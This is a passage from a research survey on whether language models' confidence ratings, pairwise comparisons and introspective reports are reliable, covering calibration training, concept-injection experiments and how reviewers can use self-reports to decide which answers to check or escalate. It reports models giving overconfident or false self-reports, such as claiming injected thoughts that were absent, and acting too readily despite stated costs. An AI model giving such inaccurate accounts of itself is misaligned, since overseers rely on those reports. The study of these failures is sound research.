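$$q(2p-p^2)+(1-q)(-p^2)=2qp-p^2$$

This is highest when *p* = *q*, so the model does best by reporting the true chance. Training reduced the expected calibration error from 0.38 to 0.05, and accuracy hardly changed.

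Guo and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found that most of it had changed little. What the model was likely to write changed most at the confidence number. Before training, the internal state at that point led to a high number for both right and wrong answers. After training, right and wrong answers were more clearly separated. The researchers concluded that training had sharpened a confidence signal the model already had.

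They also trained a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable, and this changed the later layers of the network much more. So two kinds of training about uncertainty can have quite different effects inside a model. This is only indirect evidence about the transfer experiment, because neither task involved comparing answers and the researchers trained with rewards, whereas Steyvers and colleagues trained models to copy examples.

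There is also evidence that untrained models contain useful information about their accuracy that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes on three small open models to find the direction in internal activity that predicted accuracy and the direction that predicted stated confidence. The two were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction). Pushing a model's activity along the confidence direction changed its stated confidence. With the strongest push, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on mathematics rose from 45% to 86%.

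Miao and Ungar argue that the models have the information and fail to read it out. That fits the one-signal explanation, but a low cosine similarity doesn't prove that two quantities are independent. Several features of a model's activity may be correlated, and each probe may pick up a different one.

Llama's results in mathematics are harder to explain by the readout alone. After rating training, its ratings had an AUC of 0.84, but it picked the right answer in only 56% of informative pairs. For one signal to produce both figures, each reading in a comparison would need extra noise about 6.5 times as large as the signal's own spread, so Llama's choices would hardly depend on the signal. Comparison training raised its accuracy on informative pairs to 75%.

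### The rating came after the answer and the choice before it

The two tasks also differed in timing. The model gave its rating after writing an answer, but it chose between two questions before answering either. The comparison examples used in training contained no answers.

Writing an answer may give a model new information. Miao and Ungar describe research by Kumaran and colleagues, who found that models store confidence information close to the answer and retrieve it when they have to state a number. A model that has to choose between two questions before answering either can't use this information. Training Llama to rate its answers might therefore teach it to use information that it doesn't yet have when it compares two questions.

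The difference in timing would explain much of the gap in Llama's mathematics scores. But it can't explain all the results, because GPT did better in mathematics when it chose before answering than when it rated afterwards. Llama's improvement after comparison training also shows that a good deal of information is available before the model gives either answer.

Answering and judging together may also have drawbacks. When Miao and Ungar asked a model for its confidence without asking it to solve the problem, the internal directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned in some layers (similarity up to +0.26). When they asked for both in one response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. A model may therefore use different internal information to state the same confidence, depending on what else it is asked to do.

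Shrivastava and colleagues avoided the difference in timing by showing models their own answers before asking them to compare. They didn't train the models, so we can't tell from their results whether training one judgement would improve the other under those conditions.

### Fine-tuning is often narrow

Training a model to compare questions in one subject often failed to improve even its comparisons in other subjects. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT this way, AUCc rose by 0.12 on the subject it had trained on, but by less than 0.01 on average on other subjects. The figures for Llama were much the same. GPT trained on mathematics became worse at comparing trivia answers, with AUCa falling from 0.78 to 0.69.

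This is probably because the model learned something specific to its training examples, such as which kinds of mathematics question it tends to get wrong, and not because comparing trivia answers and comparing mathematics answers are separate abilities. Training on all three subjects together carried over better to new ones.

If varied subjects help training carry over to new subjects, varied ways of asking about confidence might help it carry over from ratings to comparisons. Each model saw thousands of examples with almost identical wording, so it could learn to respond well to one form of question without changing how it responds to others. Steyvers and colleagues didn't test several wordings of each task, but they did train models on both tasks at once.

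### What joint training adds

Adding comparison examples to the rating examples in training improved ratings on the new subjects. Compared with training on rating examples alone, it raised AUC by 0.03 in both models and lowered expected calibration error by 0.04 in GPT and 0.03 in Llama.

The comparison results differed between the models. GPT's average AUCc on the new subjects rose from 0.67 with comparison training alone to 0.73 with joint training. About two-thirds of that gain came from law, where the score rose from 0.58 to 0.71. Llama's average fell from 0.69 to 0.66, and the interval for the fall excludes zero.

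The better ratings suggest that the two abilities are not completely separate, because learning to compare shouldn't otherwise help a model to rate. We would expect them if comparison training improves a signal that both abilities use, but the improvement doesn't show in the ratings until the model learns to use the rating scale. Joint training would both improve the signal and teach the model to use the scale.

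The jointly trained model also had more examples to learn from. Each comparison contains information about the model's self-consistency on two questions, so it could help in the same way as a few extra ratings. Steyvers and colleagues note that models often generalize better from larger and more varied training sets. A fairer test would give the ratings-only model the same total amount of training.

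Joint training provides less evidence about the other explanations. It didn't change the timing, since the models still rated after answering and chose before answering, and it didn't make AUCa less noisy. It does show that one model can learn both formats and do well at each, so the problem of narrow fine-tuning can be overcome.

Llama's worse comparisons are some evidence against a simple shared signal, since extra information about that signal should help both judgements. But the rating examples might also have interfered with how Llama learned to make choices. Steyvers and colleagues used the training service's default settings for Llama, and a different balance of examples or longer training might have prevented the decline.

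The researchers are more cautious in their discussion than the phrase "distinct routines" suggests. They leave open whether joint training leads a model to share representations of uncertainty between the two judgements, to report them better, or both.

### Cases where training does carry over

Other experiments have found that training on one kind of self-report can improve another. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked small open models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, asked whether they knew the answer, allowing only "yes" or "no" as a reply. The researchers made many slightly altered copies of each model and moved the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored highest. A copy that replied "yes" earned two points if its trivia answer was right and none if it was wrong. A copy that replied "no" earned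 one point whether or not its answer was right.

The researchers also calculated a finer confidence score from the probabilities of the two replies:

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

After training, this score had an AUC of about 0.75 in all three Qwen models tested, up from 0.60 in the middle-sized one. This is weak evidence that the training carried over from yes-or-no replies to continuous confidence, because the continuous score is just a more detailed reading of the same reply, so an improvement is to be expected.

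In a second, more informative test, Park and colleagues told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know an answer, which the models had never practised in training. They measured agreement, the share of questions that a model either could answer and did, or couldn't answer and declined. Agreement rose from 60% to 78% in the middle-sized model, which had also become much more accurate at trivia. In the smallest model, accuracy fell by a percentage point but agreement still rose from 52% to 65%. Some of this gain may come from a change in how readily the model declines, since agreement partly depends on that.

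These results suggest that the effects of training on self-reports can extend beyond one format. They don't directly contradict Steyvers and colleagues, because both formats here require an absolute judgement. The formats also lack the difference in timing found in that study, since in both the model judges what it knows without seeing an answer it has already written. Rewarding a model for its behaviour in two separate conversations may also change it differently from giving it sentences to copy.

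Training on comparisons can also improve decisions about single questions. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 70,000 comparisons between two solutions to the same mathematics problem. After ordinary mathematics training, they tested whether the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used an F1 score, which rises when a model declines these questions and falls when it declines others. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 66.4, compared with 60.8 for one trained without the comparisons.

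The comparisons may not explain all of the improvement. Another version of the 14-billion-parameter model, trained on a similar number of ordinary worked solutions, scored 64.4. Among models with 4 billion parameters, the version trained on worked solutions scored 67.0, and the one trained on comparisons scored 64.5. Li and colleagues also showed the model the correct answer during comparison training, and the solutions came from several models. This probably taught it to recognise bad reasoning more than to judge its own confidence across unrelated questions.

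Nobody appears to have repeated the two-way test of ratings and comparisons with other models. Steyvers and colleagues include a third model, Qwen3 VL 30B, but report only its self-consistency scores, not the effects of training. In a 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues, including Steyvers, write that it is still unresolved whether such skills in language models are general or task-specific. For now, the evidence on transfer between the two judgements comes from two models, both old by current standards.

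### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would separate the type of judgement from its timing. Researchers could train four copies of a model, one each to rate before answering, rate after answering, compare before answering and compare after answering. They would then test every copy on all four tasks. If learning to rate after answering helped a model compare after answering but didn't help it rate before answering, the main barrier to transfer would be timing, not the difference between absolute and comparative judgements.

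All four copies should get the same questions, several wordings of each task, and the same total amount of training. A fifth copy could be trained on comparisons with randomly assigned labels, to show how much of any change comes from practice with the format alone.

The researchers would also have to account for bunched ratings. After comparison training, they could train both the model and a copy that hadn't learned to compare on the same small set of rating examples, perhaps a few dozen. If the first model then rated its answers more accurately than the second, comparison training would have improved something that also helps with rating.

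Probes could show where the improvement happened. Before and after comparison training, the researchers would measure how well the model's internal activity predicts whether each answer is right, both while it is comparing and while it is rating. The main possibilities predict different results:

| What comparison training improves | Probe while comparing | Probe while rating | Ratings after the short course |
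|---|---|---|---|
| A signal shared by both judgements | Better | Better | Better than in the other copy |
| Only the step from signal to choice | Unchanged | Unchanged | No better |
| A signal used only for comparing | Better | Unchanged | No better |

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that probes worked best about 60–65% of the way through the network in the Qwen and Ministral models it tested. They beat the models' stated confidence on calibration and discrimination. A probe trained only on trivia stayed well calibrated on another set of factual questions, though it did less well on some others.

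A probe can pick up information that the model never uses in its reports, so researchers would also have to alter the model's activity for one answer at a time and check both the rating and the comparison. They could also use a method from Park and colleagues, who restored only the largest 10% of the weight changes from training and got about three-quarters of the improvement in one model. If the same small set of changes improved both ratings and comparisons, that would be further evidence of a shared signal. If each judgement depended on its own set, the result would be harder to interpret, because separate readouts of one signal would also have separate weights.

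The experiment would need several families of models, including newer ones that reason at length before they reply, because Llama and GPT responded differently to joint training. It would also need several training runs for each condition and many more pairs with one right and one wrong answer. Researchers would need roughly 4,000 such pairs for a good chance of detecting a change of 0.03 in AUCa, or somewhat fewer if the model's choices before and after training are closely related.

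## Detecting and comparing changes in a model's internal states

A model's reports about its own confidence are hard to check, because nobody can look up what its confidence signal was. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing a model's internal state themselves and asking the model about the change, because they then know what a correct report would be.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, using a method called **concept injection**. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request about other words. The result is a vector, *v*, which the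 researcher can add to the activations *h* at one layer during an unrelated conversation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number *α* sets the strength. If it is high enough, the model starts to talk about bread.

Lindsey told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and asked whether it detected one. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

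"Do you detect an injected thought?" is an absolute question because it concerns a single internal state. A comparative question asks which of two sentences has the stronger injection. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, both kinds of question and got very different results.

### A shift towards "yes"

For the absolute question, Hahami and colleagues showed the model a short sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and injected a concept while the model processed it. They then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought, and compared the logits of "YES" and "NO", which are the raw scores the model gives these tokens before the scores are converted into probabilities.

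Without an injection, "NO" scored 3.96 higher than "YES", which gives "YES" a probability of about 2% if those are the only two options. The researchers corrected for this bias by measuring how much each injection changed the gap. By this measure, the model's accuracy reached 97% for the strongest injections into the first layer.

Those injections moved the gap by 3.19 on average, which left "NO" ahead by 0.77 and gave "YES" a probability of about 32%. The 97% figure is therefore not how often the model said "YES".

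The bigger problem was that the same injections also moved the gap towards "YES" on questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The shift was 3.22, almost exactly as much as before. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999, and their average difference was about 0.01. *Introspection or entropy?*, a separate forum report on open models, also describes injections that made "YES" more likely on unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat.

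The strong first-layer injection changed how the model answered yes-or-no questions in general, so its "YES" was not a report about the injection. A high AUC wouldn't have revealed this problem. The gap between "YES" and "NO" clearly separated trials with the injection from trials without it, but the model's answer about breathing underwater would presumably have done so too.

### Comparing two injections

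For the comparative questions, Hahami and colleagues injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. In another task, they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence it was.

| Question | Accuracy from guessing | Best accuracy | Layer of the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two sentences has the stronger injection? | 50% | 83% | 3 |
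| Which of ten sentences has the injection? | 10% | 88% | 2 |

The model did well only when the injection came early in its 32 layers. It averaged 47% accuracy at comparing strengths for injections into layers 15 to 30, and it found the sentence no better than chance for injections from layer 11 onwards.

A general shift towards "YES" can't produce these results, because the possible answers are sentence numbers. Raising every number's score equally doesn't change which number scores highest, just as general overconfidence doesn't change which of two answers a person ranks higher.

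The model might still be biased toward one position, so the researchers ran each comparison twice, with the strengths swapped the second time. A model that couldn't detect the injections and always answered "1" would score 50%.

The gap between the language model's comparative and absolute answers is larger than an ordinary difference between two readouts. In the one-signal model, finding the injected sentence among ten 88% of the time requires the average signal for an injected sentence to be about 2.9 standard deviations above the average for an untouched one. With that signal and a well-placed cut-off, yes-or-no judgments of single sentences could be correct about 92% of the time, but the language model's yes-or-no answers contained nothing specific to the injection.

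A badly placed cut-off can't explain this, because the researchers measured how far the gap between the logits moved, whichever answer had the higher logit. The model seems to have had information that it could use to compare sentences but did not use to answer yes or no. The two experiments don't match exactly, though, because the researchers tested the absolute question with injections into layers 0 and 4 but not layer 2, where the model was best at finding the sentence.

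Finding one injected sentence among ten is also easier because the other nine show what the model's activations look like without an injection. With only one sentence, the model needs some other baseline.

Hahami and colleagues studied how the model made the comparison by examining its attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on, in a five-sentence version of the task. After an injection into layer 2, all 32 heads in layer 3 increased their attention to the injected sentence more than to any other. When the researchers converted the model's intermediate states into predictions, accuracy rose from 28% at layer 4 to 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. An injection into a late layer leaves the model too few layers to work out the answer.

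This success may not require much self-knowledge. Layer 2 is so close to the input that an injection there may be almost like changing the words themselves. The model could then find the odd sentence much as it would find one that didn't belong in a paragraph. Hahami and colleagues also think the model uses general-purpose mechanisms rather than mechanisms specific to introspection. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two-thirds of the way through its layers, so the two studies may have measured different abilities.

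### Training on one comparison

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) repeated the comparative tasks with six models from the Llama and Gemma families, using 1,000 concepts. When the Llama models had to choose among five sentences, the best accuracy was at or below the chance level of 20% for the model with 1 billion parameters, about 65% for the one with 3 billion and about 88% for the one with 8 billion. When the three Gemma models compared strengths on abstract concepts, their best accuracies were about 85%, 90% and 95%, in order of size.

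The researchers then trained the Llama models to find the injected sentence among ten and tested them on both tasks. The table shows accuracy averaged over all the layers and strengths tested, which is much lower than accuracy at the best setting.

| Model | Finding the sentence (chance 10%) | Comparing strengths (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% → 60.6% | 30.2% → 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% → 34.7% | 41.6% → 42.5% |
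| Llama 8B | 16.8% → 28.3% | 44.1% → 48.1% |

The training clearly improved the task the models practised, but the evidence that it carried over to comparing strengths is weaker. The paper emphasizes the smallest model's rise from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is barely above chance, after a version of the training that also taught it to name the concept.

The starting score of 30.2% is also oddly low, since a model that always answered "1" would score 50%. This model must often have picked the weaker injection, unless the scoring counted some of its answers as neither. Part of the improvement may come from correcting whatever caused the low score. Results at particular settings are better evidence of transfer, with the smallest model's best accuracy at comparing strengths rising from 50% to 100%.

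Finding the sentence with the injection and comparing injection strengths are both comparative tasks, so even complete transfer between them wouldn't explain why training on confidence ratings failed to improve confidence comparisons, or the reverse. The training prompt also supplied "Yes, I detect an injected thought" as the model's reply before it chose a sentence, so the model never practised deciding whether there was an injection.

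Researchers could train a model to find the injected sentence and then ask it the absolute question, with unrelated factual questions as a control. They could also test whether a model trained to report injections directly, like the 7-billion-parameter model described in *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), gets better at comparing them.

### Evidence from larger models

Lindsey had already checked for a general shift towards "yes" by injecting the same concepts into Claude Opus 4.1 while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answered "no", and the model did not say "yes" more often. Lindsey also considered whether the model might claim to detect a thought only so that it could mention the concept. In another version, the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, but it still detected 18% of injections.

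Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 4% and 54% of injections and Llama between 4% and 32%, counting only coherent responses. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). Injections had little effect on the models' answers to most of 20 unrelated questions.

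However, Qwen said "yes" more often when a false claim came with a similar explanation of the experiment. After being told that researchers would give it the sensation of having hands on half the trials, it reported hands 29% of the time at one layer and strength. At the same setting, it said 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its detection rates at that layer. But at many other layers, both models were about as likely to report an injection in another model as in themselves. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on the layers where this didn't happen.

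*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a different test of the "yes" explanation. If a vector makes a model detect an injection only by pushing it towards "yes", the opposite vector should push it towards "no". The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. In 23% of pairs, the model reported an injection both times, which a single "yes" direction can't explain. However, changing only the part of the vector along one direction cut detection of these concepts from 66% to 39%, so that direction still mattered a good deal.

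The same work shows how much absolute reports can depend on a cut-off. Removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 11% to 64% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7%. The one-signal model can explain both changes by a lower cut-off, without any improvement in the signal. If the average signals with and without an injection are 1.8 standard deviations apart, one cut-off gives 64% detection and 7% false alarms. Raising that cut-off until detection falls to 11% reduces false alarms to about 0.1%, which would usually look like zero in an experiment.

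The wording of the prompt can have a similarly large effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first part of a conversation, and stopped injecting them before asking about them. An injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3% with a plain description of the experiment, and from 0.8% to 39.9% with a document explaining how a model might detect injections. The same document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate.

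Injections changed the Qwen model's answers to clear factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. They changed its answers to questions the model was uncertain about, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 points. So the model had no general "yes" bias, but injections may have made its uncertain answers easier to shift.

Even without a "yes" bias, a model may detect only that something is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding trials in which they left the model's activations alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these trials as injections. Even when they could answer "injection", "manipulated prompt" or "neither", the models couldn't reliably tell the first two apart.

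These experiments don't show whether the "yes" bias is a problem only in small models, because they differ in more than model size. Hahami and colleagues found the bias with injections into the earliest layers, while most of the work on larger models used later ones. The injection strengths aren't comparable either, because Hahami and colleagues scaled every vector to the same length, whereas *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) scales the injection to the size of the activations it changes. A fairer test would use models of several sizes from one family, with matched layers and strengths.

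### Noticing without being told

The comparative questions have a serious limitation, because they reveal that there is an injection to find. A model asked which of ten sentences contains one has to name a sentence, even if it would never have noticed anything unusual on its own. An accuracy of 88% therefore measures how well the model can locate an injection it has been told exists, not how often it would report an injection unprompted or how often those reports would be false.

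Researchers could include trials with no injection and let the model answer "none". But the model would then need a cut-off again, to decide whether the most suspicious sentence was suspicious enough. Suppose that, in the one-signal model, the signal is good enough to find the right sentence out of ten 88% of the time when the model is told there is one. A cut-off that limits false alarms to 10% of the trials with no injection would still miss about a quarter of injections.

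The usual absolute question also gives the model a lot of information, since the prompt explains injections and often specifies that they happen on half the trials. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. Only two of the 50 responses suggested that the model was aware of the injected concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, leaving out the explanation led to fewer detections and more false alarms in both models tested.

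### What this means for confidence in answers

These experiments are only indirect evidence about confidence. An injected concept such as bread has nothing to do with whether an answer is right, and an artificial change may be much easier to detect than a natural difference between two confidence signals. A model could compare injections well and still be poor at judging which of two answers is more likely to be right.

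The results make it more plausible that a model can use some information for comparisons but not for absolute reports. They also suggest a check for experiments that change confidence directly. Miao and Ungar, for example, raised a model's stated confidence by pushing its activations in one direction. If the same push also raised its estimate of the chance of rain tomorrow, it might just be making the model give higher numbers. To help rule this out, researchers could push the activations for only one of two answers and see whether the model's choice between them changes.

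## Which self-reports suit which oversight decision

If a company's reviewers have time to check only 100 of a language model's answers, a ranking is enough, because they just need to find the 100 most likely to be wrong. To decide whether to act on one answer, they need the probability that it is right. To compare two models, or the same model in March and in June, they need a scale on which 80% means the same thing each time.

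| Decision | Information needed | Suitable self-report | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answers should a fixed number of reviewers check? | Order within the batch | Comparisons, or ratings with few ties | Researchers have tested how well both rank answers, mostly without real reviewers |
| Act on an answer, abstain or halt? | Chance that the answer is right | A rating checked against past results | Several tests of ratings and option probabilities; the case against using comparisons alone is inferred |
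| Pass the question to a stronger model? | Chance that the stronger model would do better | Neither format measures this directly | Several tests, with mixed results |
| Has the model changed, or is another one better? | A scale that stays fixed | Either format, tied to the same checked answers | Mostly inferred |

### Two batches of answers

Suppose a model writes two batches of 1,000 answers each, one with 20 errors and the other with 400. Reviewers can check 100 answers in each batch, and they correct every error they find.

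| | Batch with 20 errors | Batch with 400 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors left after checking 100 answers at random, on average | 18 | 360 |
| Errors left after checking the 100 lowest-ranked answers, with a perfect ranking | 0 | 300 |

The ranking helps in both cases, but nobody could tell from it which batch they had, because each ranking runs from 1 to 1,000. Rescaled scores like those of Shrivastava and colleagues don't help tell the batches apart either, because they run from 0 to 1 in every batch.

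Reviewers would learn each set's error rate as they worked, finding that 20 of the 100 answers were wrong in one set and all of them were wrong in the other. But someone deciding how many reviewers to hire needs to know this before the work starts.

Well-calibrated ratings would distinguish the two batches, averaging 98% in one and 60% in the other. But a model that is overconfident by nine percentage points, the average in the study of eleven models by Michael and colleagues, would give the batch with 400 errors an average rating of 69%, which suggests only 310 errors. Checking 100 random answers from each batch is more reliable, and would find about 2 errors in one and 40 in the other.

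### Giving a ranking a fixed scale

A ranking is more useful if it includes answers already known to be right or wrong. Suppose a team has checked 300 of a model's answers and used the model's comparisons to sort them into three groups of 100, with 97, 75 and 45 right answers. The model then compares each new answer with several from each group. If a new answer beats most of the lowest group, loses to most of the highest and wins about half its comparisons with the middle one, the team can estimate its chance of being right at 75%. Most answers from the batch with 20 errors should land near the top group, and many from the other batch should land lower.

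*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes two ways to fix the scale of Bradley–Terry scores: choosing a reference item, or requiring the scores to add up to zero. Only a reference item helps with comparing batches, because scores that add up to zero have the same average in every batch.

Batches can also differ in how spread out their scores are. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, dealt with both problems in ranking search results. A model compared the documents found by each search, which gave every document a score *θ* that was meaningful only within that search. The model also answered the same five yes-or-no questions about every document, such as whether it directly answered the query. The researchers used these answers to find a shift *α* and a stretch *τ* for each search:

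$$\text{adjusted score}=\tau\theta+\alpha$$

Because *τ* is positive, the adjustment keeps the documents in the same order. The correlation between a search's average score and the average grade from human readers rose from 0.54 to 0.80. The expected calibration error for predicting the model's own yes-or-no answers fell from 0.371 to 0.017, although the higher figure comes from treating the raw scores as if they were on a common scale. The error after adjustment was 0.054 when measured against the human grades.

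No one has shown that this method works for confidence. A model's own yes-or-no judgements could set the scale, but if the model is overconfident, the adjusted scores will be too high. Using answers that people have checked instead avoids this problem.

Reviewers can also fit a calibration curve to the ranks by checking a random sample from the whole ranking and estimating the share of right answers at each level. They need a new sample for each batch, because the same rank can mean different things. With a perfect ranking, the answer 300 places from the bottom is right in the batch with 20 errors and wrong in the batch with 400.

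A cheaper approach is to show the model one scored example before asking for a rating. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes this for models that grade other models' responses. The approach might also make confidence ratings more consistent, but one example isn't enough to build a calibration curve.

### When the fixed scale fails

A team that has checked confidence scores on trivia questions can't assume that the same scores mean the same accuracy on legal questions. *RouteNLP* (2026) describes a system that sets its cut-offs from 500 labelled examples for each task and each model. The cut-offs are meant to limit accepted bad responses to 5%, but that limit is an average over all questions and holds only if new questions resemble the labelled ones.

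The team also needs enough labels. If the true accuracy in a group is 75%, an estimate from 10 labelled answers has a standard error of 14 percentage points, compared with 4 points from 100. Strict requirements take more labels still, and to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers in a group are wrong, the team would have to check about 300 without finding an error.

Wrong labels can do as much harm as missing ones. Cacioli reports that the faulty grading program described earlier missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. A calibration curve fitted to those grades would have made both models look less reliable than they were, and by different amounts.

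Consistently wrong answers are a harder problem. If 90 of the 100 answers in a group are right, the curve gives every answer in the group a 90% chance of being right, including the ten errors. More labels would make the 90% estimate more precise but would not separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

### What the comparisons cost

Ranking 1,000 answers with 15 comparisons each takes 15,000 prompts. This may be worthwhile when the alternative is more human review. At five minutes each, reviewing 100 answers takes more than eight hours, so it makes sense to use some computing time to choose them well.

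It is harder to justify when the alternative is simply to ask a better model. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, work out the break-even point for a system that samples a small model *k* times per question and then sends a share *r* of questions to a large one. If a large-model response costs *γ* times as much as a small-model response, the system is cheaper than always using the large model only when

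$$k+r\gamma<\gamma,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma>\frac{k}{1-r}$$

If a small model samples ten answers per question and 30% of questions are escalated, the large model has to cost more than 14 times as much per answer for this to be cheaper than sending it every question. Using one answer and 15 comparisons instead would raise the threshold to about 23 times, though this figure is rough because comparison prompts are longer and their replies shorter.

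A mixed method should take fewer prompts than comparing every answer. The model could rate every answer and then compare only those tied around the cut-off. Suppose it rates 60 answers below 90% and another 300 at exactly 90%. Reviewers with time for 100 would check the 60 and use comparisons to choose 40 of the 300. With ten comparisons each, that takes 3,000 prompts instead of 10,000. The expected saving follows from the way ties limit a rating scale, but the method still needs a direct test.

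### When to act on an answer

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, set out the basic rule for acting or escalating, which here means passing the decision to a person. Suppose a wrong action costs *c*<sub>w</sub>, escalating costs *c*<sub>e</sub>, and a right action costs nothing. If the chance of being right is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>w</sub>. It is the better choice when

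$$p>1-\frac{c_e}{c_w}$$

If an error is four times as bad as escalating, a model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. An overconfident model whose stated confidence is 75% when its true chance is 65% will act too often.

A comparison alone doesn't give *p*, since both answers may be below the cut-off or both above it. A rating can be used to estimate *p* even if it isn't a true probability, provided someone has checked how often answers with that rating are right and the relationship stays the same.

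### Do models act on their own confidence?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and then saw them again with the option to abstain. It abstained on 57% of them. Wrong answers fell from 36% of the questions to 13%, but right answers also fell, from 64% to 30%, so accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 64% to 69%.

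GPT-4o's option probabilities from the first round were a much better predictor of when it would abstain than question difficulty was. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The prompt encouraged caution by falsely warning that some questions might have no correct option.

The researchers then altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. Pushing it in one direction raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and pushing it in the other lowered the rate to 7.0%. This is strong evidence that the altered state affects abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents the chance of being right, because the researchers found the direction from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. Accuracy on answered questions fell only from 59% to 54% as the model went from answering a third of the questions to nearly all of them,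 so Gemma wasn't very good at choosing when to abstain.

Models also follow instructions about confidence cut-offs imperfectly. When told to answer only above a given confidence, GPT-4o abstained more as the cut-off rose. But when its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a cut-off of about 46%, even though the instruction called for an answer. Gemma hardly responded to the cut-off until the researchers reworded the instruction.

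Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found less sensitivity to the stakes. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, with one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty *λ* for a wrong answer. Answering pays on average when

$$p-(1-p)\lambda>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The confidence cut-off for answering is 91% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 10, and 99% when it is 100. Yet raising the penalty from 0.1 to 100 barely changed how often the models abstained, and telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made little difference.

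The researchers then applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On a very hard set of expert questions, this improved all ten scores at penalties of 10 or more. Gemini 3 Flash's average, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.52 to −0.17, and GPT-5-nano's from −0.69 to −0.004. But abstaining on every question would have scored 0, which beats all ten results. The rule depends on accurate probabilities, but the models were very overconfident on these questions.

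Kumaran and colleagues told models the cut-off, whereas Wang and colleagues gave them a penalty and had them work out the cut-off from it. This may explain some of the difference. Servajean and Servajean also found that GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral models adjusted their choices when told that one of two answers was risky, but these models were choosing which answer to give rather than whether to answer.

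DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that adding explicit reasoning can help models choose correctly between acting and escalating. They asked eight models to make decisions such as predicting hotel cancellations, and told them how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases. The table shows how often two of the models chose correctly when an error cost four times as much as escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
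|---|---|---|
| Costs not stated | 62% | 65% |
| Costs stated | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning, costs not stated | 62% | 73% |
| More reasoning, costs stated | 79% | 87% |

After fine-tuning on worked examples of the calculation, the Qwen model made the right choice almost every time. But the prompt still supplied the probability, so the model had learned to apply a rule rather than judge its own accuracy. When the prompt left out the probability, the model made the right choice about 84% of the time.

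The same experiment shows why a team shouldn't compare models by how often they escalate. With no costs stated, the cut-off, meaning the supplied accuracy at which a model escalated half the time, was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Llama 3.3 70B's estimated cut-off was above 100%, so it tended to escalate even when the supplied accuracy was very high. Replacing one model with another could therefore change the number of escalations greatly without changing the number of errors. Moran and Whiting found a similar difference in cut-offs when models judged whether they could answer a question.

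Reasoning doesn't always make models more cautious. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions, including some that were unanswerable or had false premises. Training models to reason made their abstention 24% worse on average.

### Confidence in the answer or readiness to give it

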